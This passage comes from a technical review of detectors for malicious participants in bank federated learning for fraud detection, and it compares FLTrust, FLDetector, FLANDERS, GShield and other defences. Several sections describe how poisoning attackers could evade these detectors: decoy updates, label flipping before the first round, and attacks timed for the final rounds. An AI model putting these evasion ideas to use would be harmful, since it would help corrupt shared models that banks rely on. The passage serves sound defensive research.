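In FLTrust, the coordinator collects a small clean dataset by hand and trains the shared model on it in every round, just as a participant would. The result is a reference update, $\Delta_0$. Each participant's trust score $T_i$ is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference update, or zero if the similarity is negative. The coordinator then rescales every update to the length of the reference update and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

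$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\,\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

The rescaling stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending an update with a large magnitude. The formula doesn't use the number of records each participant holds, so a bank can't gain influence by exaggerating its size. However, a large honest bank also gets no extra weight for having more data.

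Suppose the clean data give a reference update of (1.0, 1.0) for the five banks in the earlier example. A, B and C get trust scores above 0.99, D gets 0.79 and E gets 0. The combined update is (0.83, 1.08), close to the honest average of (0.80, 1.15), and D still contributes to it. If C and D also sent E's malicious update of (−2, −2), Krum would select it, because the three identical updates would each score zero. FLTrust would give all three zero weight and return (1.05, 0.95).

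Cao and colleagues tested the method on five sets of images and one set of smartphone sensor readings of people's activities. With fewer than 100 clean examples, its error rate on one set of handwritten digits was 4% under every attack they tried. The rate stayed at 4% when 60% of participants were malicious, colluded and tailored their updates to the defence. Federated averaging had the same error rate with no attack. By contrast, an attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

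These are strong results, but they depend on the clean data resembling the participants' data. Cao and colleagues say that FLTrust works well as long as the two distributions don't diverge too much. With fraud they easily could. Suppose that one number in a model governs its response to mismatched locations and another governs its response to dormant accounts (real models don't separate so neatly). The coordinator's clean data contain only location fraud, so the reference update is (1, 0), and three banks take part:

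| Bank | Update | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, has seen only location fraud | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Honest, has seen only dormant-account fraud | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Attacker, wants dormant-account fraud to pass | (1, −1) | 0.71 |

The combined update is (0.88, −0.29). The coordinator has ignored the only bank that could teach the model about dormant-account fraud and let the attacker make the model worse at detecting it. This is an extreme case, but banks join a federation largely to learn about fraud they haven't seen, and the coordinator may not have seen it either.

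### Learning what honest updates look like

The coordinator can also train a model to recognise ordinary updates, instead of computing one reference update per round. Li, Cheng and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and WeBank, a Chinese digital bank, did this with an autoencoder in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019). An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a much shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. After training on ordinary updates, it reconstructs similar ones well and unusual ones badly, so an update with a large reconstruction error is suspicious.

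A participant's full model contains too many numbers for this, so the coordinator takes a random sample of them (3,000 from one layer, in the experiments). It measures the squared distance $\text{Err}_k$ between participant $k$'s sample and the reconstruction, and turns it into an anomaly score $A_k$ and a weight $\alpha_k$:

$$A_k = \frac{1+\text{Err}_k}{1+\min_j \text{Err}_j}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k\,A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j\,A_j^{-L}}$$

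Here $n_k$ is the participant's number of records, and a larger $L$ penalises high anomaly scores more heavily. Li and colleagues used $L=2$ and recommend a larger value if one participant holds much of the data. Suppose five banks of equal size have errors of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 4. Their anomaly scores are 1, 1, 1, 1.2 and 4. The first three banks each get a weight of 26.6%, the fourth gets 18.5% and the last gets 1.7%.

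The coordinator can also exclude every participant whose score is above the average, which is 1.64 here. This removes the last bank and keeps the fourth. But unless all the scores are equal, this rule excludes at least one participant, even if every participant is honest. If the last bank were honest and had an error of 0.25, the average would fall to 1.04 and the coordinator would exclude the fourth bank instead. An attacker who controls two banks could also use one as a decoy, giving its update an error of 100 to raise the average so far that the other bank's update, with an error of 4, would pass.

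The 2019 tests used FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten characters from 3,500 people. Each writer was a participant. Each round included 20 participants, 30% of whom were attackers. The attackers reversed the signs of their models' parameters, added random noise, or trained their models to increase errors. Excluding participants with above-average scores gave almost the same accuracy as federated averaging without attackers. When the attackers reversed signs, accuracy was at least 10% higher than with the geometric median, which combines updates by picking the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

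In those tests the autoencoder learnt from updates the coordinator had already collected, which is safe only if those updates were honest. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) removes this dependence by having the coordinator train the task model by itself on public data, record the model's parameters after each step, and train the detector on those. It also replaces the autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, which maps each input to a probability distribution over compressed versions instead of to a single one.

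Their argument for why this should catch attackers starts from a simple linear model. If the attackers have a share $f_a$ of the total weight and add noise $\psi$ to their models, the expected shift in the model after a training step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w]-\mathbb{E}[w] = f_a\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta\sum_{i=1}^{B}\langle\psi,x_i\rangle\,x_i\Big]\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $x_1,\dots,x_B$ are the training examples in a batch. A small $\psi$ moves the model only slightly, so an attacker has to choose between doing little damage and sending an update that stands out. This is plausible for an attacker who wants to wreck the model, but much less so for one who wants it to overlook a single mule network. The formula measures how far the model moves, and a small movement in the right numbers could be enough to hide a few hundred transfers.

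The 2020 tests had 100 participants per round and used FEMNIST, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Sentiment140 (tweets labelled by sentiment). In the tests of attacks meant to ruin the model, 30 or 50 participants were malicious. In the backdoor tests, 20 or 30 attackers trained the model to classify 7s as 5s, or to rate any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. The table gives the detector's F1 score for separating malicious from honest participants.

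| Attack | Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | Tweets (Sentiment140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Reversed signs | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lowest score, 0.87, came from a backdoor test with 30 attackers. A detector would get this score if it caught all 30 but wrongly excluded nine honest participants, and also if it missed seven attackers but excluded no honest ones, which would be a very different outcome for a bank federation.

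There are other reasons for caution. Li and colleagues trained each detector on the test portion of the dataset that also supplied the participants' data, so the reference matched that data about as closely as it could. They also set the threshold at the average reconstruction error, so the method excludes participants with above-average errors even when everyone is honest. They report a negligible loss of performance in that case, which makes sense with 100 participants, but in a federation of five the coordinator might exclude the same unusual bank every time. Neither set of tests used bank data, although WeBank uses federated learning to predict credit risk, according to Cao and colleagues.

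*From Distributed Machine Learning to Federated Learning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a general survey, cites the 2019 WeBank work and lists anomaly detection, dimensionality reduction and model interpretation tools as ways to identify malicious participants from their updates. It contains no detection experiments, so it adds no evidence that the WeBank method works, in finance or elsewhere. It also compares four open-source toolkits, including FATE, which WeBank supports. The only security features in the comparison are differential privacy and homomorphic encryption (a way of computing on encrypted data), which protect participants' data but don't identify bad updates. A later survey, *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues), suggests anomaly detection as a possible remedy for malicious participants, but warns that combining several defences could make training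 slow and expensive.

### Testing what the updated model does

An update can look ordinary as a list of numbers and still change how the model treats certain inputs. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, therefore look at how a participant's model responds to known data:

1. A trusted party trains a reference model on part of a public dataset that has examples of every class.
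2. It records the input, the activity in the model's last hidden layer and the model's confidence for each example. It then trains an "auditor" on these records. The auditor is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples without needing any abnormal ones.
3. When a participant sends its model, the coordinator runs it on the rest of the public dataset, and the auditor marks each response as normal or abnormal.
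4. The coordinator rejects the model if the percentage of abnormal responses, $h_i$, exceeds a limit $P$.

The limit comes from the reference model's own results:

$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{train}}\rvert$$

The auditor flags $h_{\text{train}}$ percent of the reference model's responses to its training data and $h_{\text{test}}$ percent of its responses to the held-out data. Raza and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

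The experiments used heartbeat recordings and motion sensor readings, with three participants, one of them malicious, which is unusually close to the size of a bank federation. The attacker used eight methods, including swapped labels, noisy data and reversed signs. On heartbeat data, where the limit was 25%, honest participants scored 10% to 22% and the attacker scored 48% to 100%. On motion data, where the limit was 30%, honest participants scored 10% to 24% and the attacker scored 81% to 100%. The method therefore caught every attack without a false alarm, though one honest participant came within three points of the limit. Each honest participant had only 40% to 50% fewer examples of one class than the others, and banks may differ by much more.

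Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a small amount of poison, and that several attackers could combine small amounts to do real harm. They also say it isn't suitable where new kinds of data keep appearing, such as in intrusion detection, where attackers keep changing their behaviour. Payment fraud seems to have the same problem. When one bank's model is the first to learn a new fraud scheme, its update may produce abnormal responses, and the coordinator would then reject the update that the other banks most need.

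Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *SecureFed*, combine a behavioural test with a comparison of updates. The coordinator condenses the updates with principal component analysis and gives participant $c$ an anomaly score $A_c$ based on how far its condensed update deviates. It also applies each update to a separate copy of the shared model and measures that copy's loss $L_c$, a measure of its errors, on a stand-in dataset. The participant's trust score is

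$$T_c = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{A_c}{\tau}\Big)+\beta\Big(1-\frac{L_c}{\max L}\Big)+\gamma\,\frac{G_c}{\max G}$$

The threshold $\tau$ comes from the stand-in data, $G_c$ is the size of the participant's gradient, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. The coordinator sorts participants into three zones by trust score and gives each zone a different weight. The last term is questionable because an attacker who enlarges an update to outweigh the others could also gain a higher trust score, whereas Kavuri and colleagues associate manipulation with small gradients.

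Kavuri and colleagues divided handwritten digits randomly among 20 participants and trained for three rounds. The attackers mislabelled one class. With 48% of participants malicious, their method reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for plain averaging. With 30% malicious, the gain was only 0.4 percentage points. The most useful result is that detection depended heavily on the test on stand-in data. The full method detected 75% of the malicious participants, compared with 67% without principal component analysis and 38% without the stand-in test. The stand-in data came from a different collection of digits from the one the participants held, which makes this a fairer test of a reference than the WeBank experiments. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only identically distributed data, and that divergence is a less reliable sign of malice when participants' data vary.

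### Letting the participants choose the judge

The designs of Raza and Kavuri depend on a coordinator whom all the participants trust. Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025) object in *FIDELIS* that this is unrealistic when the purpose is to find untrustworthy participants. They replace the coordinator with a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. Each participant trains a "judge" on the same public dataset, using 45 statistics about how the model's gradients change during clean training. The judge is an isolation forest, which finds outliers by how easily random splits of the data separate them from the rest. Participants test all the judges on held-out public data and choose one by encrypted vote. They then run every update through the chosen judge and accept an update if more than half of the participants vote for it.

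The tests used photographs of cats and dogs, with 50, 100 or 150 participants. A quarter of the participants were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. The judge detected 95% to 100% of the malicious updates in most of the later rounds, but its F1 score stayed around 70% to 75%, which implies that only about 54% to 62% of the updates it flagged were malicious. With 100 participants, it would catch nearly all 25 attackers but wrongly exclude roughly 15 to 20 of the 75 honest participants.

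The shared model was still more than 98% accurate with up to 35% of participants malicious. This result is less reassuring for banks because the participants' photographs overlapped, so the model could lose a fifth of the honest participants and learn the same thing from the rest. If it lost a bank with the only examples of a certain fraud, it could not learn that fraud from the other banks.

FIDELIS also needs a trusted reference. Whoever requests the training supplies the public dataset, and the participants' votes are only as reliable as that dataset. Carney and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier blockchain method because public data may be unrepresentative or already poisoned. FIDELIS would also require each bank to give its updates to its competitors for testing.

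### Learning from rounds assumed to be honest

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, avoid outside data altogether. They assume that no one attacks during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, which they call safe rounds. In each of these, the coordinator compares the last layers of the updates by cosine similarity, splits the participants into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as normal. It uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in that cluster, averaged over the safe rounds, as a profile of honest behaviour. Afterwards it accepts an update with similarity score $s_i$ only if

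$$\frac{\lvert s_i-\mu\rvert}{\sigma} \le z$$

for a chosen limit $z$. The profile describes the participants as a group, so it isn't a record of how each one usually behaves.

This is the only one of these experiments with data at all like payment records. Two of its four datasets are tables of network traffic, and the other two are images of clothing and handwritten digits. Half of the 50 participants, who held differing data, took part in each round, and the attackers relabelled one class as another. The table gives recall on the relabelled class, with 25% of participants malicious and five safe (attacker-free) rounds. The rival defences, which include Krum and FLAME, also had five safe rounds.

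| Data | Best of four rival defences | GShield |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (CIC-Darknet2020) | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| Network traffic (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 59.9% | 83.7% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Digits (EMNIST) | 87.3% | 97.9% |

The second row shows how overall scores can mislead. Krum's F1 on that dataset was 0.975, close to GShield's 0.981, but the model trained with Krum missed 46% of the traffic that the attackers had relabelled, compared with 16% for the model trained with GShield. Sameera and colleagues tested only label flipping. A longer safe period didn't always help, since recall on the first dataset fell from 76.8% with five safe rounds to 62.3% with 15.

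The assumption that the early rounds are safe is a serious problem for banks. In the simulation by NVIDIA and its partner banks, the shared model settled within three to five rounds, so the period assumed to be safe might last as long as the training. An employee who had already mislabelled a mule network's transfers would be poisoning the model from round one, and his bank's updates would help define what counts as honest. The banks could make the assumption more reliable by auditing their labels before training, but an audit thorough enough to rule out poisoning would reduce the need for a detector.

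### Who could supply a reference for banks

GShield and the 2019 version of the WeBank detector learn from the participants' own updates. All the other methods need data that someone has collected and checked. This is easy for digits or photographs, because anyone can check a picture's label by looking at it, but harder for fraud. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 payments has a 61% chance of containing no fraud. A reference as small as the one in FLTrust would therefore need hand-picked frauds, and whoever picked them would decide which kinds of fraud the coordinator can recognise.

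Some coordinators could use their own records as the reference. A payment operator or credit bureau already handles data from many banks, and a credit bureau will coordinate the training in the Turkish project. A reference can be much smaller than a training set, so a coordinator might well have enough data to check updates but still need federated learning because it has far too little to train the model alone.

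The banks could instead each contribute some confirmed cases. A few dozen cases with the names removed are easier to share than a bank's full customer records, though privacy law would still apply. A dishonest bank could contribute mislabelled cases, so the others would need to check them. Because banks handle payments of very different sizes, a reference made up mainly of one bank's cases could also make another bank's honest updates look wrong.

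Artificial data avoid the privacy problem, but they contain only the frauds their designers thought of. Roth and colleagues injected four kinds. A reference built from their data could show that an update had made the model worse at detecting dormant-account fraud, but it would be little help in checking for similar damage to the detection of other kinds.

The most practical version for banks is probably a library of confirmed frauds sorted by type. The coordinator would apply each bank's update separately, as in SecureFed, and measure recall on every type. A sudden drop on one type would be a reason to call the bank before excluding it. Each type would need enough cases, because with ten, one missed fraud changes recall by ten percentage points.

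Even a good library would contain only frauds that someone had already discovered. If a mule network is still undetected, its transfers may appear in the reference as legitimate payments. An update that teaches the model to ignore those transfers would agree with the reference, and the first bank to label them correctly would look suspicious.

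## Position three: compare each participant with its own past

Bank D, the honest bank with unusual customers, fared badly when the coordinator compared updates within a round, and it would fare no better against a reference dataset that contained none of D's kind of fraud. But D is probably unusual in much the same way from round to round. If the coordinator keeps a record of each bank's updates, it can check whether D's latest update is normal for D. The coordinator doesn't need its own clean data to do this or, at least in principle, an honest majority of banks.

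Comparing each participant with its own past suits banks better than phones, because a bank can join every round under a known name and build a complete record. The record also makes attacks harder, because an intruder who takes over a bank's training server partway through training has to send updates that look plausible beside the other banks' and are consistent with the bank's updates from before the break-in.

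### Predicting a bank's next update

Honest updates change as the shared model changes, so the coordinator can't simply compare a bank's update with its last one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, found a way to predict what the next one should be. Picture the loss, or error, on a bank's data as a bowl, with the shared model somewhere on its side. The bank's update points down the slope and is longer where the slope is steeper. As the model moves towards the bottom, the slope eases at a rate that depends on how curved the bowl is. The method has five steps:

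1. The coordinator estimates the curvature from how the combined update changed in recent rounds as the shared model moved. It uses this one estimate, $\hat H^t$, for every participant.
2. It predicts each participant's update from the previous one and the distance the shared model has moved since:

$$\hat\Delta_i^{t} = \Delta_i^{t-1} - \hat H^{t}\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

3. It measures the distance between the predicted update and the real one, and divides it by the sum of all participants' distances in that round.
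4. It averages the result over the last ten rounds to get the participant's anomaly score.
5. It clusters the scores. If they form distinct groups, it treats the group with the higher average as malicious and removes it.

(Zhang and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because they define updates as gradients, which point uphill. $\hat H^t$ here includes the size of the training step.)

Suppose the coordinator has expelled bank E, the attacker in the earlier example. In the last round the other four banks sent the same updates as before, which moved the shared model by their average, (0.80, 1.15). If the curvature estimate is 0.4 for both numbers, the coordinator expects every bank's update to fall by (0.32, 0.46). Bank D carries on as usual, and bank A changes abruptly:

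| Bank | Last update | Predicted update | Update sent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (steady) | (0.20, 1.60) | (−0.12, 1.14) | (−0.09, 1.18) | 0.05 |
| A (changes abruptly) | (1.00, 0.90) | (0.68, 0.44) | (−0.52, −0.06) | 1.30 |

D passes easily, although it still differs from the others. If B and C also have errors of 0.05, A accounts for 90% of the round's total error and the others account for 3% each. If all four had equal shares in the previous nine rounds, A's score rises to 0.31 and the others' scores fall to 0.23. After three rounds like this, A's score would be 0.44 and the others' 0.19.

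Whether A deserves suspicion depends on why it changed. If a new kind of fraud entered its training data once, the error should soon drop back, because the next prediction starts from A's new update. An attacker who devises a fresh manipulation every round produces a large error every time, which is the inconsistency FLDetector is meant to detect. But an employee who relabels a mule network's transfers once also causes only one large error. The bank's software then trains normally on fixed data with wrong labels, and the formula should predict its updates about as well as an honest bank's. If he relabelled the transfers before the first round, there is no such error at all. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for attackers who manipulate updates directly, so it isn't fair to call this a failure, but label flipping is probably the easiest attack for a bank insider.

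Zhang and colleagues reported that FLDetector accurately detected several attacks in tests on three image datasets. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately, and attributed this to differences between participants' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) criticized existing detectors more broadly for often mistaking honest participants for malicious ones, especially when some attackers want to ruin the model and others want to cause specific errors.

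Differences between participants can cause problems even for a method that compares each one with itself, probably because the method uses the same curvature estimate for all of them. If the true curvature for D were 0.8 instead of 0.4, its honest update would be (−0.44, 0.68) and its error would be 0.56, eleven times higher than before. D would be perfectly consistent and still look suspicious round after round. A coordinator could try to estimate a separate curvature for each bank from that bank's own updates, but the estimates would be noisier.

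### Forecasting all the updates together

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, treat the whole federation as a time series. In their method, FLANDERS, the coordinator arranges the models it receives in a round as the columns of a matrix, $\Theta_t$, with one row for each parameter. It forecasts the next matrix from the last:

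$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

$A$ describes how the parameters affect one another from one round to the next, and $B$ does the same for the participants. The coordinator chooses the $A$ and $B$ that best fit recent rounds. A participant's anomaly score is the squared distance between the model it sends and its column in the forecast, and the coordinator keeps the $k$ participants with the lowest scores. Before making the next forecast, the coordinator replaces each rejected model with an earlier one from the same participant or with the current shared model. Otherwise the poisoned model would become part of the record used for forecasting and make the next poisoned model look normal.

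The method depends on honest participants being more predictable than malicious ones. To test this, Gabrielli and colleagues followed one honest and one malicious participant for 50 rounds of training on handwritten digits, and measured how much information each model contained about the same participant's next one. The honest participant was more predictable under all four attacks they tried. All four were meant to ruin the model's overall performance, and none was a backdoor or a label flip.

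In the main experiments, 100 participants held differing sets of images and all took part in every round. With 20 attackers, FLANDERS identified all of them and no one else under three of the four attacks. Under the fourth, which computes a harmful update by optimisation, its precision was 100% on one set of images, 58% on another, and 13% on both the digits and the images of clothing. Picking participants at random would have given 20%. With 60 or 80 attackers, it made no mistakes under any attack. When 80 participants attacked the model for digits, plain averaging gave an accuracy of 11% to 21%, compared with 75% to 84% after FLANDERS filtered the updates. This is good evidence that a history can replace the honest majority that Krum and the other comparisons within a round need.

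In the same experiments, FLDetector did about as well as random picking, with a precision of 18% to 22% when there were 20 attackers and about 80% when there were 80. However, Gabrielli and colleagues drew a new random set of attackers in every round. FLDetector averages its errors over many rounds (20 in these tests) to find participants that misbehave persistently, so there was little for it to find. FLANDERS reacts to the latest change, which is large when a participant switches between honest and poisoned models. Gabrielli and colleagues defend the design by arguing that an attacker can compromise an honest participant at any time. That is true of banks too, but a compromised bank would probably stay compromised for a while.

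They also gave both detectors the number of attackers, although they present FLANDERS as not needing this information. In their tests without attackers, accuracy with plain averaging changed by at most five percentage points. But if the coordinator followed the same rule in those tests, it was given an attacker count of zero and had nobody to exclude, so the tests don't measure false alarms.

One small experiment comes closer to a bank federation. It used the digits again, with ten participants, two of them malicious. The shared model's accuracy was 75% when two participants took part in each round, 83% with five and 92% with all ten. Some of the gain must come from averaging more honest models, but the result fits the argument that a complete record helps. Gabrielli and colleagues consider the method better suited to federations of organisations than to phones.

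A federation of five banks might be too small for FLANDERS, though. To save computation, FLANDERS samples 500 of the model's parameters, which gives $A$ 250,000 entries. Gabrielli and colleagues used two rounds of history, which with five banks would provide at most 5,000 numbers to estimate those entries from. Very different forecasts would fit that history equally well, so a small federation would need a longer history or a simpler forecast.

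### Gradients and reported losses

*DeMAC* (Yang, Gu and He) uses history mainly to decide when to start checking. It scores each participant by the length of the gradient in the last layer of its model, early in local training. Once the shared model fits the honest data, honest participants' gradients become small, but an attacker who is still teaching the model a backdoor needs large ones. The coordinator uses the last 15 or 20 rounds to judge whether the shared model's accuracy has settled. Once it has, the coordinator excludes the participants with the highest scores, though it has to know how many to exclude.

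Timing made a large difference. On photographs (CIFAR-10) divided very unevenly among participants, a backdoor attack succeeded 99.98% of the time in round 400 but only 2.4% of the time in round 600. On unevenly divided digits, a slightly looser definition of "settled" started the checks earlier and cut attack success from 99.8% to 1.3%. Choosing when to start the checks would be even harder with a fraud model, because its accuracy is a poor guide to when training has settled.

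The newest of these methods is also the simplest. Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, ignore the updates and look only at the training loss that each participant reports. Their method, FL-LTD, computes the relative change since the previous round:

$$\delta_i^{t} = \frac{\lvert \ell_i^{t}-\ell_i^{t-1}\rvert}{\ell_i^{t-1}+\epsilon}$$

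Here $\ell_i^t$ is participant $i$'s loss in round $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The coordinator flags a participant if the change exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags one whose loss barely moves while still high, since that participant may not be training. A flag sets a counter, which goes down by one in each round without a new flag. The coordinator reduces the weight of the participant's update until the counter reaches zero. An attacker therefore can't regain full influence by behaving well for one round, and an honest participant that was flagged gets its influence back without an appeal.

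Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD over 20 rounds of training on handwritten digits, with five participants who held differing data, one of them malicious. The shared model reached 84% accuracy, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The number of participants is realistic for banks, but the result is hard to interpret. They describe the attack as the malicious participant misreporting its loss. Plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so a false report alone can't have reduced its accuracy to 41%. The participant's updates must have been harmful too, and they don't explain how. A more careful attacker could send the same updates while reporting a smoothly falling loss, and FL-LTD would have no basis for flagging that participant.

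### Attacks throughout, midway or at the end

An attacker can also build up a good record before attacking. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) measured how much the timing of an attack matters over ten rounds of training on handwritten digits. A quarter of the 50 or 100 participants were malicious. They attacked in every round, in the middle 30% of rounds or in the last 30%. In one attack they changed every label they poisoned to the next digit, and in another they sent fake updates that pulled the shared model towards a useless one. The table gives the shared model's accuracy in percent, first without and then with outlier detection.

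| Attack and type of model | No attack | Throughout | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, logistic regression | 86.8 | 61.9 → 78.3 | 85.3 → 86.2 | 74.5 → 82.7 |
| Wrong labels, boosted trees | 85.3 | 79.8 → 83.6 | 84.4 → 84.5 | 74.0 → 77.6 |
| Wrong labels, small neural network | 94.6 | 92.4 → 92.7 | 94.3 → 93.6 | 91.6 → 86.1 |
| Fake updates, small neural network | 94.6 | 71.3 → 81.3 | 83.9 → 92.7 | 70.6 → 83.2 |
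| Fake updates, image network | 94.5 | 9.8 → 81.3 | 11.5 → 92.6 | 9.5 → 83.2 |

Wrong labels in the middle of training did little harm because the model had time to recover. At the end of training, three rounds of poisoning often did as much damage as ten. Outlier detection usually helped, especially against fake updates, but it made the small neural network worse when the wrong labels came late. The detector judged each participant's model by its loss and its precision, recall and F1 on each digit, without using the participant's history. Mapakshi and colleagues had developed it with examples of participants already labelled honest or malicious, which a bank coordinator would not have.

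An attacker's best plan may therefore be to train honestly until the final rounds. The last updates would then break a long, clean pattern, but whether the coordinator detects this in time depends on how quickly the score reacts. FLDetector averages over ten rounds, so the first bad round gets a weight of only a tenth. FLANDERS would compare the bad update with a forecast from the round before and could react at once. A coordinator could also keep the last few versions of the shared model, so that it can go back to one from before the bad updates.

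### When an honest bank breaks its own pattern

FLDetector's prediction formula assumes that a participant's data stay the same from round to round, and honest participants had fixed data in the experiments above. But banks' data don't stay fixed for long. A bank might absorb a competitor with a different kind of customer, launch an instant-payment service that attracts a new type of scam, or receive a batch of fraud reports that changes the labels on thousands of old payments.

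A new fraud wave is the most troublesome case. It raises the loss of the first bank it hits, because the shared model hasn't learnt to recognise it. If that bank's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the relative change is 0.6, so FL-LTD with an upper threshold of 0.5 would flag the bank and reduce its influence for several rounds, when the other banks most need its updates.

Banks could avoid some of these false alarms by freezing their training data at the start of each training run, so that the record within a run would satisfy FLDetector's assumption. But if the model settled as quickly as it did in NVIDIA's simulation, training could end before FLDetector had ten rounds to average. To get a longer record, the coordinator would have to combine several runs, perhaps months apart, and the banks' data would have changed between them.

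The coordinator can at least find out about some changes in advance. A merger is public, and the federation's contract could require banks to announce new products or corrections to their labels. The coordinator could then start a new record for the affected bank. But an insider who knows the date can start poisoning on the same day, when everyone expects the bank's updates to look different. For a fraud wave, the coordinator could check whether several banks' updates shift in the same direction, although this doesn't help the bank that sees the wave first.

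*Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta et al., 2022) uses both a long and a short history of each participant's gradients to try to separate malicious participants from unreliable ones. It reports successful detection with up to 47.5% of participants malicious and 10% unreliable. Banks would find this distinction useful, because a bank that has sent amounts in the wrong currency should be contacted about the error rather than expelled.

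A participant that is dishonest from the first round has no honest history for comparison. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that FLANDERS might give such a participant a low anomaly score. They recommend using Krum or another robust rule in the first round, when there is no history. For a participant that joins later, the coordinator measures the distance between its model and the current shared model. Both remedies bring back the problem of the honest bank that differs from everyone else.

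If a bank mislabelled a mule network's transfers from the start, the training record may be more useful once someone discovers the network. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* proposes FLForensics, in which the coordinator stores information from training and later uses a misclassified input to identify the participants that caused the error. It identified the attackers almost perfectly in every experiment and, on CIFAR-10, flagged no honest participants. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest participants. For banks, the input would be one of the network's transfers, and the coordinator would not need a period of honest behaviour for comparison. The trace alone would not show whether the bank mislabelled the transfers deliberately.

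## Position four: limit every participant's influence and rely on accountability

Under the fourth position, the coordinator limits how far any bank can move the shared model, whether or not the bank looks suspicious. The federation handles blame separately, through contracts, logs and audits, because even correctly tracing an error to a bank does not show whether anyone there meant harm.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue for a similar approach. They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 devices, using images and shopping records, and tested attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. When up to 1% of devices were malicious, shrinking oversized updates worked about as well as Multi-Krum, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They question whether more complicated defences are worth using. The number of false alarms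 gives a federation of banks another reason to hesitate before relying on detection.

### How many alerts would be false

Suppose twelve banks train for 100 rounds and one of them manipulates its update in ten rounds. The detector catches 90% of manipulated updates and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The coordinator gets 9 true alerts. The eleven honest banks send 1,100 updates between them, which produce about 11 false alerts, so most alerts concern a bank that has done nothing wrong. (The manipulating bank's 90 honest updates add about one more false alert, which the table leaves out.)

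| Manipulated rounds | Manipulated updates caught | Honest updates flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1.1 | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 55 | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 5 | 11 | 31% |
| 3 | 90% | 1% | 2.7 | 11 | 20% |
| 0 | – | 1% | 0 | 12 | 0% |

All these rates are assumptions. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too low, since the detector in FIDELIS wrongly excluded roughly a fifth or more of the honest participants in tests on photographs. At a rate of 20%, the eleven honest banks would receive 220 false alerts.

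The coordinator could wait until a bank has several alerts before acting. If false alarms are random, an honest bank gets about one in 100 rounds, while the manipulating bank gets about ten alerts. Waiting for five alerts would almost always catch the manipulating bank, with about a 4% chance of wrongly singling out any honest bank. But false alarms probably aren't random. If all 11 false alarms go to the one bank with unusual customers, it will have more alerts than the manipulating bank. Waiting also takes time, and there is little time if the model settles as quickly as NVIDIA's.

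### Clipping

To clip an update, the coordinator shrinks it to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer, and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$\text{clip}_C(\Delta_i) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)\Delta_i$$

If $n$ banks have equal weight, no bank can then contribute more than $C/n$ to the length of the average. With five banks and a limit of 1.5, the maximum is 0.3 per round. An attacker who pushes in the same direction for ten rounds can still contribute 3.0 in total, about twice the length of a typical honest update in the earlier example, unless the honest banks' updates correct the damage.

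The coordinator also has to limit each bank's weight, because clipping doesn't stop a bank from gaining influence by exaggerating its size. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the size of each participant's dataset was very effective against poisoned training data.

The limit is hard to choose. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested clipping on photographs divided among 100 participants, one of whom was planting a backdoor. A limit of 1 gave no protection, while a limit of 0.5 weakened the backdoor but also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

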